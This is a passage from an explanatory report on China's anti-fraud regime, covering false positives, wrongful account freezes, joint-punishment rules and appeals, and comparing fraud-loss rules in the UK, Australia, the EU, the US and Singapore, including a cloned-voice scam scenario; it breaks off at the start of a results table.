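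There is better evidence that police in Tibet have already used an anti-crime campaign for political ends. Human Rights Watch (2020) documented how they arrested and prosecuted Tibetans for peaceful expression under a national campaign against organised crime. A 2018 police notice in the Tibet Autonomous Region asked the public to report "underworld forces" and declared some environmental, language and dispute-mediation groups illegal. In other provinces, according to Turquoise Roof, the campaign focused on crimes such as gun-running and human trafficking. This difference suggests that the effect of a crime campaign depends heavily on what local police regard as a threat.

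### Which costs come from fraud control

The evidence points to three costs: the data that the police collect, its possible reuse for political control, and self-censorship. They have different causes.

Any system that warns people in time needs some data on their calls, apps or payments, so fraud control in every country involves some data collection. But it needs neither a face scan to warn someone about a suspicious call nor a compulsory app, because texts, carriers' alerts and bank checks can reach people without one. A police force with no political aims could still pressure people in the street to install the app if it judged officers by the number of installations. Replacing those targets would remove much of that pressure without any change to the courts.

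Whether police reuse fraud data for political purposes depends much more on institutions. The Anti-Fraud Law does not limit the purposes for which police can use the leads that internet companies give them, and the ministry that receives those leads is also responsible for political security. No independent court or regulator can investigate suspected misuse of the data by officers, and Chinese newspapers have little freedom to do so.

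Police in other countries would also find such data tempting, even where independent courts and a free press made misuse easier to discover and stop. Human Rights Watch cites the international standard that interference with privacy must be necessary and proportionate, serve a legitimate aim and follow a clear public law. Stopping fraud is a legitimate aim, and a warning about a known scam site could meet the whole standard, but questioning someone about reading Bloomberg probably could not.

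Technical limits would help even where the courts are weak. If the phone did the matching and sent nothing about legitimate calls, there would be less data to reuse. But without outside inspection, users would have to trust the ministry's claim that the app worked this way.

People censor themselves when they believe the police are watching, whether or not they are. The Shanghai user said the officers' questions made him feel that they did not want him to visit foreign websites. Some Tibetans have gone much further and cut off relatives abroad. One mother in Lhasa asked her son to tell his wife in India to stop contacting her because the wife's WeChat profile showed a picture of the Dalai Lama.

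The app cannot be the main cause of that fear. Tibetans interviewed for a 2020 report by the Tibetan Centre for Human Rights and Democracy, an exile group, said restrictions on phones and the internet tightened sharply in 2016, five years before the app came out. The prison sentences explain the fear better than any software, though a compulsory police app probably adds to it.

Mistrust also weakens protection against fraud, because people who fear the app delete it and lose its warnings. The Shanghai user deleted it after his meeting with the police. According to Global Times, a man in Shandong deleted it for a different reason, because it kept flagging his acquaintances as possible scammers, and then lost 200,000 yuan to fraud. The ministry could test whether the fear of surveillance is justified by giving an outside laboratory a working Chinese phone number and letting it publish a record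 of everything the app sends.

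## People and accounts restricted by mistake

The app that kept flagging a Shandong man's acquaintances as scammers was producing false positives, meaning legitimate calls, accounts or people flagged as fraudulent. Any system that screens a whole population for a rare crime produces many false positives, even if its software is very accurate.

### Why most alarms are false

In an example with invented numbers, 100 out of one million phone calls are fraudulent. A detector catches 99% of the fraudulent calls and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It therefore flags 99 fraudulent calls and 9,999 legitimate ones, so about 99% of the calls it flags are legitimate.

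If a share p of calls is fraudulent, and the detector catches a share c of those and wrongly flags a share f of legitimate calls, then the share of alarms that are correct is pc / (pc + (1 − p)f), which is just under 1% in the example. Catching every fraudulent call would barely change this result. Cutting wrong flags from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 9%. For half the alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one legitimate call in 10,000.

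Payment platforms also have high false positive rates, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. Fraudsters usually talk to victims on one platform and take the money on another, so neither company has enough information to be sure a payment is fraudulent. In the researchers' test, Alipay's usual warning was followed by nearly 400 legitimate payments for every case of fraud. This ratio somewhat understates the warnings' accuracy because it leaves out frauds they prevented.

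### Staged responses

A high rate of false alarms matters less if the first response is mild. The table continues the example, in which every flagged call is assumed to come from a different number, 98% of honest owners to pass an identity check and 80% of fraudsters to fail it.

| Response | Effect on honest callers | Fraudsters cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Send a warning text to the person called | Almost none | None directly |
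| Suspend every flagged number at once | 9,999 lose service | 99 |
| Check identity, then suspend those who fail | 9,999 checked, 200 lose service | 79 |

If a wrongful suspension lasts three days, suspending everyone immediately deprives honest people of about 30,000 days of service. Checking first cuts this to 600 days, but the checks take about 3,300 hours at 20 minutes each, and 20 fraudsters keep their numbers. The Anti-Fraud Law requires carriers to check first, by re-verifying a suspicious phone card before they suspend it.

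Money is harder to handle this way because gangs move it on within minutes, so police and banks often freeze an account before investigating. The harm to an innocent account holder then depends mainly on how quickly police and banks release the money.

### Innocent people paid with stolen money

In June 2025, a Shanghai man surnamed Chen sold 106 grams of gold jewellery through the second-hand app Xianyu. He met the buyer in person and received 83,400 yuan, 80,000 of it in his bank account, according to 澎湃新闻's *网上卖黄金卷入电诈8万元被划扣，驻马店市公安局称新蔡警方程序违法* (2026). That evening he learned that police in Xincai, a county in Henan province, had frozen the account. The 80,000 yuan ($11,000) had come from a 12-year-old in Xincai who had lost 399,000 yuan to fraudsters using a parent's bank card. Chen took his records of the sale to a Shanghai police station the same night. A month later, the Xincai police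 accepted that he was not involved in the crime. The next day they took the 80,000 yuan from his account and gave it to the victim.

每日商报's *货拿走了，钱到账了银行卡却被冻结了？* (2026) describes the same trick in Hangzhou. A man the newspaper calls Huang advertised two sets of gold panda coins. The buyer sent a "nephew" to collect them, and Huang received 127,000 yuan from a fraud victim in another province. The gang left with the gold, and Huang's bank card was frozen the next day. He went to his local police, who caught the "nephew", and the card now works again.

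Both frozen accounts had received stolen money, so a more accurate detector would have flagged them too. The mistake would be to treat the account holder as a criminal or make him pay for the crime. Unless the police recover the gold or the money from the gang, either the seller or the victim has to bear the loss.

Account freezes hit exporters hardest during the Card Breaking Campaign. A police officer in Hangzhou told Sixth Tone (*In China's Export Hubs, a Crackdown on Shady Banks Is Causing Chaos*) that when officers find an illicit account, they freeze around 100 others connected to it, directly or indirectly. The officer said people who could document their transactions would be fine.

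Caixin's *Small Businesses Face Frozen Bank Accounts in Crackdown on Telecom Fraud* (2021) describes an exporter in Shenzhen who could not use a card holding more than 200,000 yuan because 184 yuan of gambling money had reached it. Caixin's reporter joined a chat group of more than 400 traders in Yiwu, a wholesale hub in Zhejiang province, who had complained about freezes, and heard of four or five similar groups. A trader told Sixth Tone he had added about 5,000 affected people to such groups. These rough figures come from the people affected, and there is no official count to compare them with.

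Many of the traders had taken risks. Hu Ting, who exports zippers, let foreign clients pay her in yuan through third parties in China, which also saved her a 10% tax. Underground banks also used some of the accounts that handled such payments. This explains why police looked at the traders, but it hardly justifies blocking 200,000 yuan because of 184 yuan.

The freezes also harmed people whose own accounts still worked. *China's small exporters see bank accounts frozen amid 'massive crackdown' by police* describes a Guangzhou clothing manufacturer left with thousands of unsold garments, partly because police had frozen the Chinese accounts of her African buyers. Some Yiwu traders began waiting outside the bank and withdrawing each payment in cash as soon as it arrived. Money mules do the same, so the freezes made honest customers look more like criminals.

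Police can also freeze an account that has received no stolen money. A food blogger whose post China Digital Times translated found all her accounts frozen after the parent of one of her students reported a scam. Police had gone through the parent's bank statement asking which accounts belonged to the scammer. The parent had paid tuition into the blogger's account but did not recognise it. The blogger had to work this out for herself. Her accounts were still frozen when she wrote the post, the morning after the parent phoned to apologise. Weibo's censors removed the post. This is one person's story, but a single phone call could have prevented the error it describes.

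### Phone numbers and cash withdrawals

Nobody seems to have published how often the authorities restrict phone cards by mistake. They had dealt with nearly 200 million cards by the end of 2025, so even a 1% error rate would mean they had restricted nearly two million legitimate ones.

Families often share phone plans, which can make honest people look suspicious. 和 and 赵 (2025) report that banks in Zhejiang refused to open accounts or activate cards for older people whose phone numbers were registered to someone else. One customer's number was on a daughter's family plan. The bank asked for either a transfer of the number or proof of the relationship from the police, but the police no longer issue such certificates when a household registration booklet already shows the relationship. Several banks accept the booklet, but children who marry and move out may no longer be listed in it. Their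 parents may then need old records from the police station where the family was once registered.

China Mobile found 1.4 million cards in one city whose users did not match their registered owners, and some of those cards must belong to families like these. In their case, a mismatch is a reason to ask about the card but poor evidence of fraud.

Sources disagree about whether a 2022 rule on large cash transactions ever took effect. Caixin's *Chinese Banks Required to Strengthen Due Diligence for One-Off Withdrawals* (2022) reports that the central bank told banks to check more carefully anyone who deposited or withdrew over 50,000 yuan in cash, and that an official gave telecom fraud as one reason. Customers would have had to state where the money came from and what it was for. Ji reported in the South China Morning Post that the central bank then postponed the rule for "technical reasons".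 China Daily later described it as in effect since March 2022, but The Standard's *China eases cash transaction reporting rule in draft AML overhaul* reports that it was never implemented, which fits the postponement better.

In a 2025 draft, regulators proposed dropping the blanket 50,000-yuan requirement. The final rules took effect in January 2026 and require banks to verify the sender's details on transfers abroad of 5,000 yuan or more, according to Sinoblawg's *China is Tightening Foreign Exchange Control from 1 January 2026*. But banks can still question customers under their own anti-fraud checks, as banks in Chongqing do.

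### Penalties for places and relatives

Some restrictions affect people because of where they are. Article 35 of the Anti-Fraud Law allows the police, finance and telecoms departments to take temporary measures in regions with serious fraud, with approval from the State Council's anti-fraud body. The article does not limit these measures to suspects, so they could affect everyone in a region. By contrast, officials must have a strong suspicion about an individual before they can ban that person from leaving the country for such a region.

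Some local governments have also penalized people for being related to suspects. Quangang, a district in Fujian, made the families of people involved in online fraud ineligible for government subsidies, according to Sixth Tone's *Fujian District Punishes Relatives to Deter Scams, Sparks Debate*. Other local notices restricted the education, employment and social insurance of offenders' spouses, children and parents.

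These penalties led to the clearest official criticism of the anti-fraud campaign. In December 2023 Shen Chunyao, head of the national legislature's Legislative Affairs Commission, told lawmakers that the notices were inconsistent with the Constitution and several laws, and that his commission had urged departments to abolish them. He said people should answer only for their own misconduct (Cao (2023), in *Collective punishment 'should be abolished'*). Changhao (2024), in *Overview of New Amendments to China's Criminal Law & Charity Law*, confirms that the decision concerned the families of telecom fraud suspects.

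The commission acted after residents asked it to review the notices. The procedure worked in this case, but the commission usually just sends a request to the authority that issued the document. Nine months later, Zhou Shihong, a member of the national political advisory body, was still calling for a ban on such measures by government bodies, companies and other organisations, according to Caixin's *Punishing People for Their Relatives' Crimes Comes Under Scrutiny in China* (2024). The campaign group Safeguard Defenders believes that officials increasingly pressure families to make fraud suspects return from abroad, but it describes its evidence of a wider rise in collective punishment as anecdotal.

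### The 2024 joint-punishment rules

Until late 2024, penalties for lending out a bank card varied from place to place. *New Regulations on Telecom Fraud* (Tan, 2024) describes a man in Sichuan, given the pseudonym Luo Ye, who answered an advertisement for part-time work in August 2023. For 1,200 yuan, he let a stranger move 20,000 yuan through his card, though he suspected something was wrong. Police detained him for ten days, and he then found all his cards frozen. For a time his employer could not pay his salary. With a police certificate, he could use one card at a bank counter. He received no written notice and learned only by asking officers that the restrictions would last five years under provincial rules.

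Four agencies led by the police ministry replaced such arrangements with national rules, which took effect on 1 December 2024. The rules cover people who supply accounts as well as the fraudsters, as Wang (2024) reported in *Measures to be tougher on cyberfraud*. 环球网's *重磅！这一联合惩戒办法今起施行！* (2024) explains that city-level police can list anyone who illegally sells, rents or lends three or more cards or accounts, does so three or more times, or does so to three or more people. They can also list anyone who helps others pass identity checks on the same scale, or who opens even one card or account under a false identity. To list someone below these thresholds, they need provincial police to agree that the case had a serious impact and deserves punishment. Luo lent one card, apparently once, so under the new rules local police would probably have needed that approval.

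People on the list can withdraw or transfer money only at a bank counter, apart from automatic payments for tax, social insurance and utilities. They lose their payment accounts and cannot get new phone cards. Their names go on a public list of seriously untrustworthy people and into the credit database that lenders use. They have ten working days from the notice to ask to keep one phone card that was not involved in fraud.

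The restrictions last up to three years for people with a criminal conviction and up to two for others, according to Caixin's *China Fleshes Out Telecom Fraud Rules to Ensure Punishments Fit the Crime* (2024). They can last five years for repeat offenders (Xinhua's *China to enforce tougher measures against telecom fraud* (2024)). The rules do not apply to conduct before the Anti-Fraud Law took effect, and they penalize only the offender, not relatives.

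Before the restrictions begin, the police must give the person written notice of the reasons, how long the restrictions will last and the right to appeal. The appeal goes to the same police force, which has three working days to list the documents it needs and 15 working days after receiving them to reply in writing. If the police were wrong, the correction goes to the ministry and the other agencies, and companies then have ten working days to lift the restrictions. A successful appeal could therefore take nearly six weeks, plus the time needed to pass paperwork between agencies.

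This procedure is much better than what Luo faced, but it covers only people on the list. It doesn't help someone like Chen, whose account the police froze during a criminal investigation.

### Appeals in practice

No figures on appeals against freezes seem to be public, so the evidence comes from individual cases. These tend to be worse than average, because people whose appeals succeed quickly have little reason to contact a reporter, but the cases still show where the procedure fails.

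One problem is that the police who freeze an account may be far away. Police in Zhangjiajie, more than 1,000 kilometres from Yiwu, froze Hu's account. She took a 17-hour train there with her business documents and avoided detention, but lost the 3 million yuan ($460,000) in the account. Other traders travelled as far as Tibet and Xinjiang. Yiwu's government opened a help centre that prepared traders' documents and coached them for questioning, but it had no power over police elsewhere. The trader who ran the chat groups said few people had regained access to their accounts.

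The same problem appears in a complaint to a newspaper-run website in Hunan, 华声在线's *张家界永定公安分局冻结资金的投诉* (2026). The complainant wrote that police in Zhangjiajie froze a card holding about 32,000 yuan in wages in June 2024, and that the money went to a district finance office that December. The complainant also reported receiving no notice and having already sent the police bank statements and chat records. The police replied in August 2026, asking the complainant to bring identity documents, the card and account papers in person. The website marks the complaint as dealt with. The claim that the money was wages is unconfirmed, but the public police reply gives no reason for the freeze or the transfer.

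Chen had a strong case but needed more than a year to win it. After other routes failed, he applied to the Xincai police for compensation in March 2026. They refused, and he went to the city police above them. On 4 August the city police ruled that Chen had received the money in good faith, that the county police should have recovered the victim's loss by catching the criminals, and that taking his lawful income had broken legal procedure. The ruling shows that an appeal can succeed when a higher office reviews it. It also suggests that an appeal is much less likely to succeed when it goes to the force that made the mistake, as most do.

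### The case for accepting some errors

The authorities' main argument for intervening early is that waiting would be worse. Before the law passed, the National People's Congress Standing Committee's constitutional office argued that the state had to act before a fraud was complete because fraud gangs are organised, work across borders and leave little money to recover, and because many victims are elderly or very young. The office accepted that some of the new powers affected citizens' rights and that misuse could harm people. As a safeguard, it pointed to Article 5, which requires anti-fraud work to follow the law and protect legitimate rights. Article 4 also calls for precise measures that let normal business continue.

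The argument is strong for short freezes. Suppose police freeze 100 accounts holding 80,000 yuan each, and only one belongs to a gang. If they release the other 99 after three days, the innocent owners lose about 1,300 yuan in total interest at 2% a year, and a victim gets back 80,000 yuan.

A freeze that lasts for months is harder to justify, because the interest lost is then the smallest part of the harm. Ma Bushuang, another Yiwu trader, owed his suppliers the 5 million yuan that police in Xi'an had frozen. Creditors waited outside his door every evening. He told Sixth Tone that his wife had decided to divorce him because of it and that he had thought about killing himself. He got the money back after months of petitioning. The need to act quickly justifies freezing an account before checking it, but not taking months to check it.

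### Who pays for a wrongful block

The Anti-Fraud Law fines banks that fail to act against fraud, but not banks that block honest customers. A blocked customer could try to sue a bank that ignored an appeal, but the provable loss from a few weeks without a card would usually be too small to justify a lawsuit.

*农行烟台西关支行严把账户风控关口* (水母网, 2026) promotes the account checks at a branch of the Agricultural Bank of China in Yantai, Shandong province. Before unfreezing an account, staff review each transaction and ask how the customer uses the card and what the payments were for, with the aim of ruling out any improper unfreezing. The article makes no similar promise to prevent improper freezing, and it describes the anxious customers at the counter as people in need of reassurance and education.

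Police have similar incentives. Forces publicise how much money they stop and how quickly they return it to victims. These are good aims, but an officer who wants to return money quickly has a reason to spend little time on the account holder's claims. The victim also tends to live locally, while the account holder may live several provinces away. The child's family in Xincai could walk into the county police station, but Chen was in Shanghai.

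Article 45 makes officials criminally liable for serious abuse of power or neglect of duty. This could in theory cover a reckless freeze, but an officer who fails to stop a payment could also be accused of neglect, so the article does little to discourage unjustified freezes. A ruling like the one in Chen's case could do more if the county has to repay him, because police who must replace money they wrongly gave away have a reason to check whose it is first.

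## How other countries divide duties and losses

A Chinese victim who approved a payment to a fraudster usually bears the loss. In the UK, the victim's bank normally has to refund the payment. Australia, the EU, the US and Singapore divide losses in other ways. These systems also differ in who must act against a scam, what the state learns about people and where customers can appeal. Results elsewhere are a useful comparison for China's, because fraud has fallen in some places that have nothing like the Anti-Fraud Law.

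### The British refund rule

Since 7 October 2024, UK payment firms have had to refund individuals, very small businesses and small charities that fraudsters trick into sending money within the UK through Faster Payments, the system for instant bank transfers. British regulators call this "authorised push payment fraud". A matching rule covers CHAPS, which handles large payments.

A victim can claim at most £85,000 (about $110,000). The Payment Systems Regulator, which wrote the rule, first proposed no limit and then set one of £415,000 in December 2023. Its *Faster Payments APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2024) explains that it cut the limit again, less than two weeks before the rule took effect, after payment firms warned that very large claims could bankrupt smaller firms. Of 147 responses to the consultation, 120 favoured the higher limit, but 100 of these responses came from individual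 consumers, and the organisations were evenly split. The regulator calculated that 99.8% of cases would still fall under the new limit.

In the UK, the victim's bank and the firm that received the money split the cost of reimbursing the victim equally, according to A&O Shearman's *The UK's authorised push payment (APP) fraud reimbursement scheme*. This gives the receiving firm a direct reason to look for money mules among its customers. A Chinese bank that fails to spot a mule risks a fine but does not normally bear the victim's loss.

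A bank can refuse a refund only if the customer was grossly negligent. The Payment Systems Regulator (2023) limited this to four failures: ignoring a warning, reporting the fraud late, not answering the bank's questions and not cooperating with a report to the police. A bank cannot use this exception against a vulnerable customer. It can also deduct up to £100 from each claim by any other customer. Clicking past a general pop-up, as some of the victims Wen and colleagues interviewed had done, is unlikely to count as gross negligence. The bank has to prove that the customer was grossly negligent, whereas in China a victim who sues has to prove the case against the bank.

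The Payment Systems Regulator's *Practical insights for consumers and firms* explains that a customer who disagrees with the decision can complain to the firm and then go to the Financial Ombudsman Service. The ombudsman is independent of the banks and the police, and it can also hear complaints from people whose bank wrongly blocked a payment. A separate law from October 2024 lets a bank hold a suspicious outgoing payment for up to four business days, while China's Article 18 sets no time limit.

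Under the rule, little personal data has to reach the state. Firms send figures on their claims to Pay.UK, the company that runs Faster Payments, and the regulator uses those figures to check compliance. The police learn about a particular victim mainly when someone reports the fraud.

### What the British rule changed

Victims now get far more of their money back. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that people made about 438,300 claims in the first 18 months, of which 301,500 fell under the rule. Firms returned 88% of the money lost in those cases and closed 82% of claims within five business days.

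Critics had predicted that guaranteed refunds would make people careless. The regulator sees no sign of this, because firms rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care. But that figure is weak evidence about how people behave, because it depends on how often firms choose to reject claims on this ground. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of the PSR's APP scam policies* (2026) found that one firm had done so in more than a quarter of cases and others never had.

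The amount of fraud the rule prevented is less clear. Frontier Economics compared April to December 2023 with October 2024 to June 2025 and found that losses of the kind the rule covers fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. Fraud losses per million pounds sent through Faster Payments fell from £181 to £116. Several firms told the evaluators that the prospect of refunds was the main reason they had invested in better checks, or had strengthened the case for doing so.

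The firms with the worst fraud rates before the rule improved the most. Frontier Economics takes this as a sign that the rule caused the fall, because those firms had the most to gain from better checks. But unusually bad figures also tend to improve on their own. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams performance report* (2026) shows that losses in the first half of 2024 were already 18% lower than a year earlier, before any firm had to pay. Some firms may have acted early because they expected the rule, so Frontier Economics left most of 2024 out of its comparison. Like the Anti-Fraud Law, the rule took effect everywhere on the same day, so there is no unaffected group to compare against.

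The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* puts the rule's net benefit at £17 million to £29 million a year. This is the £73 million fall in fraud minus the £44 million to £56 million that Frontier Economics estimates firms spent on extra checks, claims handling and compliance. But losses on payments to foreign accounts, which the rule does not cover, rose by £39 million a year over roughly the same period. If that whole increase came from gangs moving fraud abroad because of the rule, it would cancel out the net benefit. How much of the increase the rule caused is unknown, and foreign losses might have risen anyway.

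By contrast, UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade body, reports that authorised payment fraud rose by 19% to £576.4 million in 2025. It rose by a further 22%, to £316 million, in the first half of 2026, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Replying to the evaluation, UK Finance (2026) explained that Frontier Economics dates a fraud by when the victim paid, while banks date it by when they close the claim. The evaluators counted only losses that victims claimed within six months, so they missed many slow romance and investment scams. Victims of romance scams make an average of 9.7 payments before they realise what is happening. UK Finance's figures also include business payments and payments abroad.

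Refunds may raise the recorded total. A person who loses £60 on a fake concert ticket has more reason to tell the bank if it will refund the money. This would fit Frontier Economics' finding that the number of scams dipped and then rose again in 2025, mainly because of low-value purchase scams.

Estimates of the share of losses that victims recover differ by source. UK Finance reports 61% for 2025 across all authorised payment fraud. The regulator's running figure is 88%, and its press release on the evaluation gives 97% for claims that fall under the rule. Both organisations have an interest in the result, since the regulator is judging its own policy and UK Finance's members pay the refunds.

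The banks' sharpest complaint is that online platforms and phone carriers don't contribute to refunds, although two-thirds of authorised payment frauds in 2025 started on online platforms and 17% over phone networks. In UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), the banks ask Ofcom, the communications regulator, to impose tougher fraud duties on the largest platforms under the Online Safety Act. The Payment Systems Regulator plans a consultation in December 2026, but it will focus on making banks apply the rule consistently, according to the regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026).

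### Australia and the EU bring in the platforms

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework Act 2025 covers almost the same kinds of companies as the Chinese law. It applies to banks, phone companies and digital platforms, which the Australian Treasury (2025) defined as social media, search engines and instant messaging. An instrument that took effect on 23 May 2026 brought these industries under the Act, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Stage 1 of the Scams Prevention Framework* (2026). The government published draft codes for each industry five days later. Companies must start meeting the main duties on 31 March 2027 (Australian Treasury, 2026), so the system has no results yet.

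The Act sets general principles, and ministers set the details in the codes. Baker McKenzie's *Australia scams prevention draft code and rules released* (2026) lists the duties as governance, prevention, detection, reporting, disruption and response. A bank, for example, cannot meet them by refunding customers while it leaves known mule accounts open. A company that breaks them faces a penalty of up to A$50 million for each contravention, according to Gilbert + Tobin (2026). That is more than 40 times the maximum fine on a company under the Anti-Fraud Law.

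In Australia, unlike in Britain, compensation generally depends on whether a company broke its duties, as it does under China's Article 46. A victim complains first to the companies involved and can then go to the Australian Financial Complaints Authority, an independent body that handles disputes for all three industries. Companies had to join its scheme by 1 September 2026. The authority can examine the companies' records so that the victim does not have to. Victims can also sue for damages under the same test. The government has proposed that companies automatically refund verified losses under A$3,000 without a full investigation.

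Australia is more careful about early intervention than China is. The 2025 Act protects a company from lawsuits for blocking suspicious activity while it investigates, but only for 28 days, and only if the response is proportionate and the company promptly reverses any mistake. Chen, by comparison, went without his 80,000 yuan for over a year. Companies send their scam reports to the competition and consumer regulator, which does not do political policing. The Australian Treasury (2026) asks in its guide to the drafts whether they strike the right balance with personal privacy.

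The EU's new Payment Services Regulation is also still pending. The European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal in November 2025, and the Parliament's economic committee approved the text on 5 May 2026, according to MLex's *Revised EU payment services rules formally approved by lawmakers* (2026). According to PwC Legal (2026), payment firms will have to monitor both outgoing and incoming transactions and check that the recipient's name matches the account. A receiving firm will also have to freeze any transaction it finds suspicious.

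The EU's refund right is much narrower than the British one. According to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, customers get a full refund if a fraudster deceived them by posing as an employee of their payment firm and they report the fraud to both the police and the firm. The right does not cover victims of fraudsters who pose as police officers, bosses or relatives. Freshfields notes that when a customer did not approve a payment, a firm that suspects the customer of fraud can delay the refund for up to 15 business days but must give its reasons in writing.

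The more original part of the deal will make a platform liable to payment firms that have refunded victims if someone told the platform about the fraudulent content and it left the content up. China fines platforms for poor monitoring and the state keeps the money, whereas the EU lets the bank that refunded the victim recover the money from the platform, so what a platform owes can grow with the harm. But liability starts with a report about particular content, so a gang that uses AI to produce a new version of an advertisement every hour can keep ahead of the reports unless regulators or courts treat near copies as the same content.

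### Caller authentication in the US and China

American law concentrates on the phone call. Anyone with the right equipment can make a call display a false number, because the signalling systems that connect carriers were built for a small group of companies that trusted each other. A pair of technical standards called STIR/SHAKEN addresses this. The carrier where a call starts vouches for the caller's number with a digitally signed token, and the carrier at the other end checks the signature before the phone rings. The highest of the token's three grades means that the first carrier knows the customer and the customer's right to use the number, and the lowest means that it knows only where the call entered its network.

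Congress passed the TRACED Act in late 2019, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required carriers to use the STIR/SHAKEN call-authentication system from 30 June 2021. The results are disappointing. *Robocalls* (Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues, 2026) reports that Americans received an average of 2.56 billion robocalls a month in 2025, the most since 2019, though the total includes lawful calls such as school announcements. STIR/SHAKEN cannot fully authenticate calls that start abroad or pass through older phone circuits, and robocallers have adapted to exploit both gaps. There might still have been more robocalls without the system, and an earlier American study found that they were declining.

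Altwlkany and colleagues at the communications company Infobip monitored unadvertised phone numbers, about 12,000 in the US and 102,000 elsewhere. Excluding callers who rang only once, they logged 8.7 million calls between June 2025 and February 2026, about 95% of them to the American numbers. Each available American number received nearly 700 calls on average, compared with about four for each number elsewhere. More than 90% of the numbers outside the US received none.

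The gap is so large that the US almost certainly has a worse robocall problem. But the American phone numbers changed so often that calls reached 240,000 different ones, and some may have been on calling lists since an earlier owner had them. The count also includes unwanted calls of every kind and leaves out gangs that find their victims on dating sites.

China has its own standard for caller identification, GB/T 43779-2024, which took effect on 1 November 2024. Like STIR/SHAKEN, it uses cryptographic tokens to let the receiving side check a call. The main difference is that the American token confirms the right to use a number, while the Chinese standard is meant to authenticate the person calling, which real-name registration makes possible. GB/T denotes a recommended standard, so publication alone does not oblige carriers to adopt it. No figures on its use appear to be public.

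The Chinese approach could give call recipients more useful information, and it would also give carriers, and potentially the police, more information about who is calling whom. Neither standard stops a mule from calling with a phone card registered in their own name.

Italy has tackled spoofed calls without identifying anyone. Since 19 November 2025, its operators have rejected calls that come from abroad but display an Italian number, an average of 7.5 million a day, according to Altwlkany and colleagues. China's carriers also block spoofed calls and label foreign ones. Simple filtering of this kind may matter more than either cryptographic standard.

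The US is the only one of these countries with a rule about AI voices on the phone. In February 2024 the FCC ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as an "artificial" voice under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. A company therefore needs the recipient's consent to make such a call, and recipients can sue for at least $500 per call. The ruling makes enforcement easier in one respect, because whoever brings a case doesn't have to prove that the call was fraudulent. They do have to show that the voice was artificial, which is getting harder, and find the caller, which is hardest when the gang is abroad.

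American victims have little protection after a scam call. Federal law makes a bank refund a transfer that somebody else made without the customer's permission, even if the customer was tricked into giving away the password. If a fraudster tricks customers into making the transfer themselves, the bank generally owes them nothing. Zelle, a payment network owned by large banks, has required refunds for some impostor scams since 2023, but this is its own policy, not a legal requirement.

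### Singapore's middle course

Singapore's system looks the most like China's, but it has strict limits on some of its powers. The police Anti-Scam Command works with partner banks, traces money and warns victims. The Singapore Police Force reports that in 2025 it sent over 26,000 victims more than 32,800 text alerts urging them to stop paying. Officers also stopped 1,266 people referred by financial institutions over suspicious transfers. That is about one resident in 4,800, while Chinese police gave one face-to-face warning for about every 200 residents that year. People who are unsure about a call or message can ring the ScamShield helpline, 1799, at any hour.

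Singapore divides losses from phishing under the Shared Responsibility Framework, which its central bank and telecoms regulator introduced in December 2024. In phishing, scammers use a fake message or website to get a victim's login details and then take the money. If the bank failed one of its listed duties, such as sending an immediate alert about an outgoing transfer, it bears the loss. If the bank met its duties but the phone company failed one of its own, such as blocking texts from unauthorised senders, the phone company pays. If both met their duties, the victim bears the loss.

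Singapore's framework is clear and quick to apply because everyone can check a short list of duties. However, it leaves out most victims because it does not cover payments that a customer approved. In 81.8% of Singapore's scam cases in 2025, the victims made the transfers themselves.

Singapore relies on stopping these victims' payments, if necessary against their wishes. Under the Protection from Scams Act 2025, in force since July 2025, a police officer who reasonably believes that someone is about to pay a fraudster can order banks to restrict that person's account. An order lasts 30 days, and the police can extend it up to five times. The account holder can still ask for money for living expenses.

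Singapore's power to restrict accounts is meant for people whom officers and relatives have failed to persuade. The Reddit posts studied by Wang and colleagues suggest that such people are common in romance and investment scams. The power is more intrusive than anything in the British system, which lets people make the payment after a short delay and refunds them later. But Singapore's Act specifies whose account the police can restrict and for how long, while Article 20 of China's Anti-Fraud Law leaves both to later rules. The weak point in Singapore is that appeals go to the Commissioner of Police, whose decision is final, so the police review their own orders, as they usually do in China.

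| | Who must act | Who pays when the victim approved the payment | What the state receives | Where to appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Carriers, banks and platforms, led by police | Usually the victim | Leads and risk data about individuals | Usually whoever imposed the restriction |
| UK | Mainly banks and payment firms | Both payment firms, up to £85,000 | Claims statistics and victims' reports | Independent ombudsman |
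| Australia (from 2027) | Banks, phone companies and platforms | A company that broke its duties; small refunds proposed | Reports to the consumer regulator | Independent complaints body, then courts |
| EU (agreed rules) | Payment firms; platforms once someone reports content | The payment firm, if the fraudster posed as its staff | Victims' police reports | National complaints bodies and courts |
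| US | Mainly carriers | Usually the victim | Victims' reports | Bank regulators and courts |
| Singapore | Banks, carriers and platforms, with strong police powers | Usually the victim | Bank referrals and victims' reports | The police commissioner, for account restrictions |

### One cloned voice under six systems

The differences matter most when AI makes the deception convincing. Suppose a gang phones a mother using a clone of her son's voice, and she sends the equivalent of £10,000 to an account in her own country.

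In the UK she would probably get at least £9,900 back, most likely within five business days. She would not have to show that the voice was fake, because the rule requires only that someone deceived her into paying. In the EU the new refund right would not help her, since the gang impersonated a relative and not her bank. Under the American rule the call would be illegal, but she could sue only if she found the caller, and her bank would generally owe her nothing.

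Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework would not cover her. A restriction order could protect her only if someone noticed in time, which is unlikely with a single urgent payment. In Australia, from March 2027, her loss would be too large for the proposed automatic refund, so she would depend on a finding that her bank, the recipient's bank or a carrier had failed. In China she would have to make a similar case herself or wait for the police to recover the money.

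Britain's refund rule holds up best as fakes improve because refunds don't depend on anyone detecting a fake. It also has the most obvious drawback, since banks will pay more refunds if AI lets gangs deceive more people, and they may respond by blocking more payments, charging customers more or turning away those who look risky. Frontier Economics found more delays on risky payments in the first year but no clear evidence of wider harm, though one year is too short to rule it out.

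Most of these systems leave out the AI provider. The EU's AI Act requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them, a duty that only honest users will follow. Australia's draft codes cover platforms, so they could apply more easily to an AI-made advertisement on a social network than to the tool that made it.

### Comparing the results

Fraud has fallen in some of these places and risen in others.

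| Place | What the figure counts | Change |
|---|---|---|
| China | Recorded telecom fraud cases, first half of 2026 | Down 15.6% |
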